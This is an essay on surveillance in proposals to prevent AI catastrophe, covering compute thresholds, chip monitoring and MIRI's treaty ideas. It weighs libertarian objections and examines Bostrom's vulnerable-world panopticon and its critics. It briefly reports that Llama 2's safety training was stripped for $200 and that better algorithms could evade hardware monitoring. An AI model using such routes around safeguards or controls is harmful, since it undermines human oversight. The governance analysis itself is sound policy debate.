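# Surveillance in AI-risk governance proposals and the libertarian objections to it

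## What AI-risk proposals would watch, and why many of their authors distrust watchers

Surveillance is the systematic collection of information about people's conduct by a party able to act against them. Several proposals for preventing a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) depend on it to some degree. Under these proposals, governments or companies would track the specialised chips that AI needs, the computations those chips perform, the customers who pay for them, the researchers who improve AI or, at the extreme, everybody. Watching machines counts as surveillance only so far as it reveals what people do. Many people who fear such a catastrophe are also libertarians, who hold a strong presumption against state coercion, search and censorship and expect anyone who wants an exception to argue for it case by case.

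Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works to prevent human extinction by AI. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) counts himself among the "liberaltarians" raised on Robert Heinlein's novels, and opens with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. He nevertheless asks for a law that would gather the expensive chips used to build and run large AIs into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He writes that it would be beneath his dignity to pretend that this is not force, but defends it as predictable force, which people can avoid by learning the rule and following it. Checking whether they follow it would require knowing where the chips are and who has held some back.

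### Why the watching starts with chips

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. During training, chips process an enormous body of text or images and adjust billions of numbers until the model's output is useful. During inference, chips use those numbers to answer a request. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, while a single copy of the finished model runs on very few.

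Regulators can measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). They can then set a threshold above which a developer must declare the run, submit to checks or stop. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences, because those models might help someone design a weapon. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposes a ban on developing any model above an agreed number of operations.

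Who falls under such a rule depends heavily on the compute threshold. Compute is usually counted in H100s, which are data-centre chips from Nvidia. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts the H100's peak speed at 990 trillion operations a second and assumes that a real training run achieves about 30 percent of that. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take some 43,000 H100s ninety days, or eight H100s more than 1,300 years. Eight H100s cost about $240,000 and could perform 10²³ operations in roughly sixteen months, so a small firm or a rich hobbyist could reach a threshold at that level.

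Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for regulating compute rather than the other ingredients. First, large data centres are hard to hide, and the paper cites an estimate that only about 140 of the size class that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 existed in 2023. Second, whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, but nobody can recall a published algorithm; the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Third, officials can count chips and measure their speed. Fourth, very few companies make chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human*, compares compute to enriched uranium and adds that, unlike with uranium, manufacturers can build security features into the chip itself.

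Monitoring hardware is least effective for inference and small models. Once a developer has trained a model, anyone with a copy can run it on hardware that no inspector would notice. In 2023, researchers used $200 and one chip to remove the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose parameters Meta had published. Algorithms also improve every year, so any given ability takes less compute to achieve. A government trying to restrict a particular ability would have to keep lowering its compute threshold, and each reduction would cover more people. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, acknowledge this problem on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, they predict that better algorithms could eventually get around any hardware monitoring, and they call for a ban on the research as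 well.

### Five objects of monitoring

Inspectors who monitor sites and chips use satellite images, sales records, a chip registry or checks on chips' locations. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, deals with location checks. Inspectors learn almost nothing about most people, who own no data-centre chips. They learn which chips an owner has, where she keeps them and how much she could compute with them. Scott Alexander, in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), says that nobody would take away an existing laptop or phone.

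A map of data centres does not show which models run inside them. To find that out, an inspector has to watch the computations, and how much confidential information he sees depends on how closely he watches. If he sees only the number of operations and whether they are for training or inference, he learns the size of a company's investment, which rivals would like to know and AI developers increasingly keep secret. If he can read the data, he sees research code, the documents of the data centre's other tenants and, where the chips serve a chatbot, whatever its users have asked.

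Most organisations rent their compute, so sellers are a natural source of information about customers and users. Know-your-customer rules require sellers to identify their customers, and the 2023 order told the Commerce Department to write such rules for foreigners who rent enough compute to train a model using 10²⁶ operations. The sellers' records contain a name, a means of payment and a quantity. An AI company's chat logs reveal much more about a person's thinking, because people ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics.

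Monitoring researchers means learning what they study, with whom, and what they intend to publish. Sastry and colleagues reject people as a point of control, partly because talent is hard to measure and partly because privacy and freedom of association and thought rightly limit what a government may do. MIRI's draft treaty would nonetheless restrict some research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined monitoring whole populations with a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear. It would record almost everything about a person.

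These objects are hard to keep separate in practice, because a monitor who learns too little from one has a reason to ask for another. The scale of a rule matters as much as its object. Sastry and colleagues would exclude consumer hardware and small-scale AI computing, and they point out that no individual, university laboratory or start-up works at the scale of 10²⁶ operations. Yudkowsky and Soares would let a private person own only about eight H100s without monitoring. A limit that low covers the same object as a registry of giant data centres but affects a quite different set of people.

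### The commitments at stake

The presumption against coercion allows some laws but puts the burden of proof on whoever wants them. Few of the libertarians in this debate are anarchists. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who prefers the term "classical liberal", describes the state as a tragic necessity. In *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he opposes nearly all AI regulation, including rules on algorithmic design, misinformation and most business uses.

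Limits on search rest on a related idea, that suspicion should come before looking. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires a warrant to have probable cause and to describe the place officers will search and the things they want. A registry or a workload monitor reverses this order by collecting information from every owner to find out which of them deserve suspicion. Libertarians also object to censorship before publication. They would let people speak and hold them responsible afterwards for any harm. A research ban conflicts directly with this principle because it is meant to prevent certain findings from ever existing.

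Another fear is that powers will outlive their purpose. Ball compares regulation to brush that builds up in a forest until someone burns it off. The worry is more acute with monitoring, because a government that inherits a working system for watching people can turn it to repression at once, a danger critics call turnkey totalitarianism. Some advocates of a halt share the worry. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, list a stable global dictatorship among the catastrophes to avoid, alongside extinction and war. They favour an "Off Switch", the legal and technical capacity to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work everywhere. In their comparison of four futures, the Off Switch scores "low" for the risk of loss of control, misuse and war, but "mid" for the risk of locking in a bad regime, no better than the score for leaving the industry mostly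 alone.

### "Libertarian except for AI"

A libertarian can accept some of this because the presumption against coercion has always had an exception for people who harm others. Yudkowsky bases how a product should be regulated on whom it can kill. If it endangers only customers who understand the risk, he leaves the matter to them and the company. Cigarette smoke harms bystanders, so he leaves it to cities and countries, which can try different laws while people choose where to live. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could kill people on the other side of the planet, who never agreed to the risk and have nowhere to move, so he would regulate it by treaty.

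Soares (2023), in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk*, reaches a similar conclusion from property rights. A factory owner whose lead dust poisons the child next door should pay for the damage. If the possible damage exceeds everything he owns, he keeps the profits if things go well but leaves others with the uncovered loss if they don't, which Soares regards as a form of theft. Ordinary liability insurance is useless against extinction because nobody would be left to collect, so an AI developer would have to pay everyone in advance for bearing the risk. Soares prefers this arrangement in principle, but he supports a state-enforced shutdown because no existing institution could set and collect the premiums.

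In 2023, contributors to LessWrong, a web forum where much of the AI-risk debate takes place, discussed the consequences of regulation. A libertarian who favoured regulating AI began the discussion to explain why people like him held that view. Many libertarians oppose regulation because it slows technology and growth, but someone who expects a particular technology to kill everyone within a decade or so wants it slowed. He need not believe that officials can tell a safe AI from a dangerous one, only that they will delay development while researchers work on the technical problem. If he thinks disaster is nearly certain without intervention, he can favour regulation even while expecting government to make matters worse nine times in ten, because most of those cases would have ended in disaster anyway.

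The same contributor passed on a numerical case in which the reasoning fails. Suppose that without regulation there is a 90 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of a good future. Regulation adds ten years and cuts the chance of extinction to 80 percent, but in three quarters of the surviving worlds an authoritarian government controls the AI. The chance of a good future then falls from 10 percent to 5. Whether regulation is worthwhile depends on the three-quarters figure and on whether life under such a regime is much better than extinction. The contributor thought that warnings about centralised power would seldom persuade people who shared his premises, because they doubt that anyone will learn to control a superintelligence in time. Another participant questioned whether delay helps, arguing that halting chip production for a year in 2003 would have added almost nothing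 to safety research, which advances faster when researchers have capable systems to study.

None of this settles how probable a harm must be before the state may act. Libertarians accept air travel, though every flight puts the people below it at some slight risk. In the replies to Soares's proposal, one commenter calculated a premium for the AI companies. He used an estimate by superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, that AI has a 0.38 percent chance of causing an apocalypse before 2100. He valued the world at twenty times its annual output and spread the premium over 77 years, which came to about $100 billion a year. By the same formula, anyone whose activities carried more than a one in 25 million chance of ending the world would owe a million dollars a year. Another commenter objected that there is no past record of apocalypses on which to base the premium.

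Legal writers in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, answer that governments can act without exact probabilities, as they already do in regulating climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. They are right, but libertarians normally count uncertainty against the person who wants to coerce, and the precautionary approach reverses this. Ball avoids most of the difficulty by choosing a harm with better evidence behind it. He is sceptical that AI will kill everyone, but he notes that existing systems might already help an attacker cripple hospitals or banks. If an attack did $5 trillion of damage, a developer worth $800 billion could not pay for it, and so has too little reason to prevent it. Neil Chilson disputes the premise that superintelligent AI will kill us in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason.

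Who judges the risk is a harder problem, since the judge would probably be the state. One commenter on Soares's proposal, himself sympathetic to hardline libertarianism, complained that it punishes people for harm that somebody else expects them to cause, and that officials could abuse their discretion in judging this. Another thought that a claim of invisible harm could be a pretext for restricting almost any liberty. Ball particularly fears that national-security agencies will see how powerful the technology is and keep it for themselves, so he wants private institutions to stand between government and the AI companies. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, that governments already hold the power to ban dangerous technologies and that nuclear treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. This is a fair answer about a ban on building something, but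 a weaker one about monitoring, because arms inspectors visit weapons sites and factories, while several of the AI proposals would look at tools that ordinary people use to write and think.

The monitors would also watch people who do not impose the risk. A company that trains a superintelligence endangers everyone. A hobbyist who runs weather simulations on nine H100s does not, yet the rule that Yudkowsky and Soares propose covers him. They admit that something would be lost, but they justify the limit by comparing the two possible mistakes: if it is too low, a few people cannot pursue interesting projects, and if it is too high, everyone dies. They are weighing losses, though the hobbyist has violated nobody's rights, and the same reasoning would equally support a limit of four chips, or of one. A libertarian who accepts the argument from imposed risk therefore still needs another principle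 for deciding where monitoring should stop. Sastry and colleagues suggest a few, including an exemption for small-scale computing, periodic review of which chips the rules cover, and legal safeguards on every control.

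## Bostrom's vulnerable world and the "high-tech panopticon"

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 article in *Global Policy* by Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers what it would take to survive an invention that let almost anyone cause a catastrophe with ordinary household materials. Bostrom's answer is that everyone would wear a camera and microphone around their neck. A law about giant data centres, by contrast, affects few people because few can afford one. Bostrom's argument covers all technology, and AI enters it mainly as the software that would interpret the recordings.

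### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to pulling balls out of an urn, where each ball is an idea, a discovery or a technology. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can take balls out of the urn but cannot put them back. In an interview for WIRED's *Technology That Could End Humanity* (2019), he summarised the vulnerable world hypothesis as the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball.

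Bostrom's main illustration involves the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret. If he asked colleagues to stop publishing without giving a reason, few would listen, and if he explained, he would spread the idea. Suppose the US government then closed every physics department. The expelled students would speculate about the reason, and some would guess correctly. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments would confiscate glass and batteries, pay informers, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possession. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, because in the pessimistic one law and order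 collapse.

Bostrom's formal hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, which today would be 1.2 billion people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He deliberately sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He presumes that even people who are highly suspicious of government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could stop the occasional destruction of whole regions.

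The semi-anarchic condition is the present state of the world, and it has three features. First, states cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even if more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes it. Second, no mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people have a wide range of motives. Most act largely from self-interest, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Even well-run countries cannot prevent every murder, but they survive because one murderer can do only limited damage.

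### Four kinds of vulnerability

A black ball could do its damage in several ways, and they differ in how much anyone would gain from watching individuals.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Example | What watching individuals would achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that members of the apocalyptic residual carry it out | "Easy nukes": a bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | A great deal, because police would have to stop each attempt beforehand |
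| Type-2a | A few powerful actors gain the means to devastate civilisation and strong reasons to use them | "Safe first strike": a nuclear power can destroy its rival's arsenal without fear of retaliation | Little, and it might do harm; states need a way to restrain one another |
| Type-2b | A great many people gain from slightly damaging acts, and the damage adds up | "Worse global warming": emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C | Usually little, because governments can penalise polluters afterwards |
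| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden danger that responsible, well-coordinated people miss | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the Earth into strange matter | Nothing obvious; more caution among the people in charge could help |

A technology that is harder to use can still create a Type-1 vulnerability if it is more destructive. Bostrom imagines a semi-skilled team of five who need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same team could in a year produce a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because one success anywhere would be enough to end it.

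The case for watching everyone therefore rests almost entirely on Type-1, and Bostrom does not classify AI as Type-1. He mentions a race to build superintelligence as a possible Type-2a case, in which the leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. On that classification, the remedy is an agreement among a few states and companies, and only they would be inspected. AI would move towards Type-1 only if people could build a catastrophic system on hardware that anyone can own. Yudkowsky and Soares propose very low chip limits because of that worry.

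### Why only policing and global governance are general enough

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technology, change people's motives, police them before they act, and govern the world effectively. Restricting technology could work as a general solution only if inventive activity stopped almost everywhere, and he would count the resulting permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself. But he does favour slowing dangerous lines of research relative to protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage work on laser enrichment of uranium and speed up work on monitoring disease outbreaks. This gives the world more time, but it is no solution if destroying things remains easier than protecting them however far technology advances.

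Changing motives may reduce the danger only slightly, even if it greatly shrinks the apocalyptic residual. Nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be, so nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Bostrom suggests spreading that uncertainty roughly evenly over orders of magnitude, so that a number between 10 and 100 is as likely as one between 100 and 1,000. Suppose the apocalyptic residual has 8,000 members. The dangerous inventions are then those that require between one and 8,000 attackers, a range of 3.9 orders of magnitude. Halving the residual removes the danger only from inventions that require between 4,000 and 8,000 attackers. That range covers 0.3 orders of magnitude, or about 8 percent of the danger, which is consistent with Bostrom's own guess of 5 or 10 percent.

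Narrower measures also have gaps. Secrecy cannot prevent independent rediscovery. Controls on materials work for uranium but would fail if a weapon could be made from something as common as glass. Deterrence has no effect on people willing to accept any punishment, and risk assessment helps only if it leads to some other measure. That leaves preventive policing, meaning a state's ability to stop almost any individual or small group before they act, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate.

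Some vulnerabilities would require both preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom writes that if one malicious use of a pathogen could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to go without continuous surveillance of its citizens or some equally reliable safeguard. He compares a state that refuses because its constitution protects privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. This extends the libertarian exception for people who endanger others to a whole country, on the grounds that protecting its own citizens' liberty endangers foreigners.

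Bostrom suggests that anyone trying to reduce the danger might begin with partial measures rather than the panopticon. He would focus on biotechnology, where he thinks black balls are most likely. Laboratories could vet their staff and track dangerous materials, suppliers could verify their customers' identities, and a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that nobody else needs a synthesis machine. The AI proposals that concern chips, customers and researchers resemble these measures much more than they resemble the panopticon.

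### The freedom tag

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive surveillance might look like. The name recalls the prison Jeremy Bentham designed so that a guard could observe any inmate at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex where "freedom officers" work around the clock. An officer watches and listens, and may speak to the wearer to ask for an explanation or a better view. If that doesn't settle the matter, the officer can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

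People may take the freedom tag off only in places that have adequate sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts, and it can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Software and other people also monitor the officers. In a variant, the system sends an anonymised clip to 100 random citizens and forwards it to the authorities if at least ten of them find it worrying. Encryption would no longer protect anyone's messages, since the cameras could see the keyboard and the screen. Bostrom says in a note that he chose the Orwellian name deliberately, to remind readers of all the ways such a system could be used.

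Bostrom estimates that if the cost of monitoring one person for a year fell to about $140, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 percent of global output. For eight billion people that is $1.12 trillion a year, so the claim holds as long as world output exceeds $112 trillion. At that price he expects a net saving even without any black ball, because the system would nearly eliminate many forms of crime and much of the spending on police, courts and prisons. This benefit ought to worry a libertarian, because it gives governments a reason to run the system in ordinary times.

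### A false-alarm calculation

Bostrom does not give an error rate for the software, and a great deal depends on it. What follows is arithmetic for illustration. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, which among eight billion people makes 8,000. Assume that a detector is 99.9 percent accurate in both directions, so that it flags 99.9 percent of plotters and clears 99.9 percent of everyone else. If it judges each person once:

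- it flags 7,992 plotters and misses 8;
- it flags 0.1 percent of the 7,999,992,000 others, which is almost exactly 8 million people;
- the chance that a flagged person is a plotter is 7,992 in 8,007,984, or about 0.1 percent.

This detector would put about a thousand innocent people under suspicion for every plotter. Bostrom speculates that after the loss of a few great cities the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for each real plotter, and he mentions a policy of locking people up when some set of unreliable indicators puts the probability that they are plotters above 1 percent. To meet even that standard, the detector would have to clear 99.99 percent of innocent people, and the authorities would still imprison 800,000 of them.

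The result is different if an alarm leads only to a conversation, as it usually would in Bostrom's design. Suppose the software judges everyone once a day and an officer spends five minutes on each alarm. About 83,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could handle the 8 million daily alarms, and the average person would have to explain herself once every thousand days. If the software judged people every waking hour, she would have to explain herself about every two months, and the stations would need 1.3 million officers on duty each day. A government could afford either number of officers. The system would then depend on whether an officer can recognise, in five minutes, a plotter who knows that the call may come.

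The eight misses are a different problem. In the "easy nukes" case, they could mean eight ruined cities, which civilisation would survive. If one person could kill billions, even one miss would be too many. Repeated checks would give the software more chances to catch all eight, but a plotter who had learned what it misses would continue to avoid detection.

### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom argues that there may be no time to build such a system once a black ball comes into view, though most people would prefer to wait until then. A leading laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill on a mass scale. The authorities would then have days or hours to act, but a reliable system of universal monitoring would take many years to build. He therefore considers building it in advance and keeping it on standby.

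Bostrom admits that this creates a danger too. He quotes the privacy writer Julian Sanchez, who in 2013 imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the police could activate only with a warrant. Sanchez wrote that the police might respect the law for years, but that the cameras would be hard to remove and too powerful in the hands of people who panicked or meant harm. Bostrom writes that "Developing a system for turnkey totalitarianism means incurring a risk", even if nobody intends to turn the key.

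One of Bostrom's two replies is technical. Designers could require several independent parties to consent before the system operates, and give each official only the information she legitimately needs. Cryptographers have already done this on a small scale. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford devised a way for police to compare encrypted lists of the phones near several crime scenes and learn only the numbers that appear on every list. Engineers who want to check AI chips without reading the data have since pursued the same idea. But the consent requirement protects people only while the parties who must consent remain independent, and a government set on repression would begin by undermining their independence. Bostrom thinks there might be no fundamental technical barrier to such a system, but leaves open how likely anyone is to build one.

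His other reply is that if governments start building a surveillance system in a calm period, they could include safeguards and might thereby forestall a cruder system improvised in a crisis. This is plausible if a crisis is coming. If none comes, the system brings the risk that Sanchez described without that benefit, and people have to decide whether to build it before they know whether a crisis will come.

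Bostrom also names harms that don't depend on a coup. "Improved capabilities for social control could help despotic regimes protect themselves from rebellion", he writes, and an intolerant majority could use surveillance to impose its views on every part of life. People who believed everything they said was recorded might become bland and conventional. The legal scholar Neil Richards makes a related argument about intellectual privacy, that new and unpopular ideas often form in private, so people who are always watched will have fewer of them. Bostrom also sees a possible benefit, that strangers who know they are safe from one another might trust each other more. One critic doubts that such trust would be worth much, because part of the value of trusting someone comes from the possibility of being let down.

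### Whether Bostrom recommends it

The body of the article supports readers who say that Bostrom does not advocate the panopticon. He calls the truth of the hypothesis "an open question", though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He writes that the strength of the reason for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and that other considerations may outweigh it. Philosophers call this a *pro tanto* reason, one that counts in favour of something without settling the matter. He states that the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments."

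Bostrom's article opens with a box headed "Policy Implications", where he writes that for a general capacity to deal with inventions that democratise mass destruction, civilisation would need "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". In some scenarios, the system would have to be in place before anyone had invented the technology. Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, read the article as a policy proposal. He wrote that Bostrom demands continuous surveillance and control of every citizen of every state, and he treated this as a challenge to political liberty and technological progress in general.

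Several readers objected that the demand applies only in a world where one person could use a pathogen to kill billions. Tabarrok conceded that he had been careless in describing surveillance as Bostrom's one-size-fits-all cure, but he stood by the rest. His essay assumes that the urn contains black balls, and he argued that the box is a recommendation for anyone who makes that assumption. He thought it hard to deny that Bostrom recommends the panopticon if preventing catastrophe is the only value considered.

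The same dispute arose over *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the study of existential risk by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. It described the article as arguing that extreme surveillance and policing are needed, which an authoritarian state might take over. A critic called this uncharitable and quoted Bostrom's paragraph on the dangers. One of the critique's two authors replied that what matters is how readers take the work. Bostrom had chosen a policy journal and had made turnkey totalitarianism the centrepiece of interviews, including one with the podcaster Sam Harris. He had also presented the hypothesis at the TED conference in 2019. A popular version in the magazine Aeon ended by telling readers who might be able to influence policing or global governance that fundamental changes there might be the only way to stabilise civilisation.

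Another participant complained that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible and often take their priorities from philosophers, use such writings to guide policy and then defend them as mere hypotheses. He thought Bostrom should have either published the piece as philosophy, with a warning against applying it, or dealt properly with the history of totalitarian surveillance, and he considered six sentences on the dangers far too few.

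Bostrom's defenders are right about the wording, but the complaint about emphasis is also fair. It does not depend on the publicity, because the last paragraph of the journal article gives nearly the same advice as the end of the Aeon essay. Bostrom says he will write almost nothing about the downsides because they are already well known, so the article describes the panopticon in detail and its victims only in outline. When demands for a pause in AI development became common in 2023, people who followed this debate had already argued for several years over whether preventing a catastrophe requires surveillance.

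### How many people would use a black ball

Some critics doubt that enough people want mass destruction. One distinguishes terrorists, who threaten violence to get something and may accept less, from cults that want the end of the world for its own sake. Negotiating with such a cult is useless, but these groups are rare and probably less competent and less well connected. A plotter also needs knowledge and materials. The same critic notes that appalling acts already look feasible and that some people want to commit them, yet they rarely happen, so either the acts are harder than they seem, the plotters are inept, or the police are better than people think.

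Bostrom points out that both Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. More generally, he argues that among billions of people there will be some who would do almost anything, whether from hatred, delusion, extortion or a wish to see what happens. The claim that such people are few is no answer, since a few would be enough, and the claim that they are inept holds only while the weapon requires skill.

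In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a blog post that predates the journal article, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted on historical grounds that technology has been moving the world towards "easy nukes". He added a 2012 remark by the technology writer Kevin Kelly that a person working alone today can kill no more people than one who lived 200 or 2,000 years ago. This is hard to believe, because nobody had explosives 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, whom Bostrom thanks for comments on the article, supplied better evidence. He plotted an index of weapons' lethality over time and found that it rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, the AK-47 rifle and the nuclear bomb were about equally lethal, and the heavier weapons required large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do.

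The lethality of small groups has stayed flat historically, which is a reason to give the hypothesis a lower probability. But that record is weak evidence about whether a single discovery could break the pattern, which is how Bostrom describes a black ball. He never claims that small groups have been growing steadily more lethal.

Hanson also worried that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and cited policymakers' response to extreme predictions about nanotechnology. Bostrom similarly observes that the Cold War superpowers achieved only limited disarmament despite living in fear of annihilation for decades. He infers that the world should build stronger institutions before it needs them. But Hanson's remark suggests that the officials who would build and run the panopticon are the same people who handle such scenarios badly.

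### Whether defence can keep up

Tabarrok replies that technologies change how dangerous other technologies are, so for every black ball in Bostrom's urn there may be a white one that neutralises it. Cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems would deal with an engineered virus as well as surveillance would. He gives the example of an urn that holds only a black ball and the white ball that neutralises it. People who draw one ball at a time have an even chance of drawing the black one first and dying, but they survive if they draw both together.

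The advantage grows with the number of pairs. With two black balls and two antidotes, people who draw one ball at a time survive only if each antidote comes before its own black ball, a one in four chance. If they draw two at a time, three of the six possible first draws are safe, and their chance rises to one in two. Tabarrok concludes that a free society with many inventors working quickly is safer than a cautious one.

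The weak point in Tabarrok's argument is the assumption that an antidote works as soon as someone discovers it. A reader objected that an attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Tabarrok replied that by "antidote" he means something powerful and cheap enough to counter the black ball even if both appear together. Against a virus that costs $5 per infection, this might be a vaccine at $1 a dose. On this definition, his conclusion follows, but nobody knows whether such antidotes exist for every weapon. Bostrom suspects that none may be possible against nuclear explosions.

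Bostrom's argument also depends on a definition. One of his defenders explained that a Type-1 vulnerability is, by assumption, one that devastates civilisation despite masks and vaccines, so something like mass surveillance must be necessary. Tabarrok replied that surveillance is then necessary only because the definition has excluded everything else. He is right about the logic, but there is still a factual disagreement about whether protection against particular weapons, especially engineered pathogens, can become cheap and universal in time, and neither the urn nor its rival version resolves it.

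### The state as a source of catastrophe

Tabarrok thinks that a global surveillance state would make catastrophe more likely, even if defence fails and a black ball is coming. He argues that a government that must prevent every dangerous act for ever has to stay in power for ever, so it will suppress dissent and find scapegoats. It will also hold back harmless technologies, because any new industry could create rivals. Tabarrok counts massacres and famines in which states killed their own people among the closest approaches so far to Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent of humanity. He also expects that a state so afraid of losing power would research new weapons itself, and would want to keep a nuclear arsenal and a powerful AI.

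Tabarrok also worries about the AI itself, which would receive most of what people see and hear and could summon armed police. He wrote that AI safety researchers all agree that this would be a disaster. When a commenter asked how he knew, he admitted that he had no survey.

He also argues that being able to solve a problem does not make a government willing to solve it. Governments could abolish farm and fossil-fuel subsidies, but they keep paying them because the beneficiaries are organised and everybody else is not. A world government would have more layers of bureaucracy and no foreign rival to expose its failures. Bostrom's defenders reply that he calls for *effective* governance, and that calling a solution trivial for an effective government is not a prediction that real governments will adopt it. This reply defends the article's wording, but the practical question is what real governments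 would do with the surveillance equipment.

Bostrom concedes much of this. He warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, and that if a pernicious ideology captured it, political progress might end permanently. In a note, he imagines rulers for whom an AI police force has removed the usual penalties for killing their own people, and classifies this as a Type-2a vulnerability. His remedy for one kind of black ball could therefore help produce another. He thinks the tradeoff might still be worthwhile, but he does not estimate either risk.

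One reader suggested that strong surveillance of particular activities could be temporary, because humanity may be passing through an unusually dangerous period. Tabarrok answered that this works only with a reliable way to take the powers back, and that Bostrom describes none. Nobody in the exchange proposed one. Tabarrok's argument is weaker where he supposes that the 15 percent of humanity who would resent such a regime might be killed for it, since a state that sees everything can usually contain its opponents without executing them.

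### Whether surveillance creates the people it looks for

Milan Ćirković, of the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade, objects that Bostrom treats the apocalyptic residual as fixed. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment for Global Policy, he proposes that totalitarianism adds people to it. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution and years later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If surveillance and policing gradually bring on totalitarian rule, they may radicalise more people, and the larger residual will then seem to justify more surveillance.

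A character in a novel is weak evidence, and Ćirković asks for further research. But he cites a long line of scholars on the nihilism that totalitarian movements encourage, so the mechanism is credible. The size of the effect matters more, and reasoning in orders of magnitude, as Bostrom does, supports Bostrom's case. If halving a residual of 8,000 people removes about 8 percent of the danger, doubling it adds only about 8 percent, and a tenfold increase adds roughly a quarter. On these terms, surveillance that stopped most attacks would still be worth having, though surveillance that stopped few would leave people with more enemies and little protection.

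Ćirković defends Bostrom against the charge that he wants a totalitarian state, and accepts that something like the panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky world. But he would first try to look inside the urn. Researchers could map possible technologies and their connections, like the technology tree in a strategy game, and steer away from the dangerous branches. He compares this to a mechanic who doesn't know all the parts of a car but knows which groups of them tend to fail.

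Critics will say that the space of possible inventions is too large to map, and Ćirković replies by listing experts who wrongly declared things impossible. A more serious difficulty is that, as Bostrom notes, risk assessment can increase risk by generating dangerous information. If the mapmakers published a good map, the apocalyptic residual could use it to find the black balls. If they kept it secret, they would have to persuade other scientists to avoid certain research without explaining why, which Szilard could not do.

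## The 2023 dispute over policing a pause in AI development

Bostrom described his panopticon as a way to guard against a weapon that anyone could make at home. In 2023, critics of a halt to AI development began to argue that enforcing one would eventually require similar surveillance, because building AI of a given capability takes less hardware every year. Some supporters of a halt replied that nobody was proposing such surveillance.

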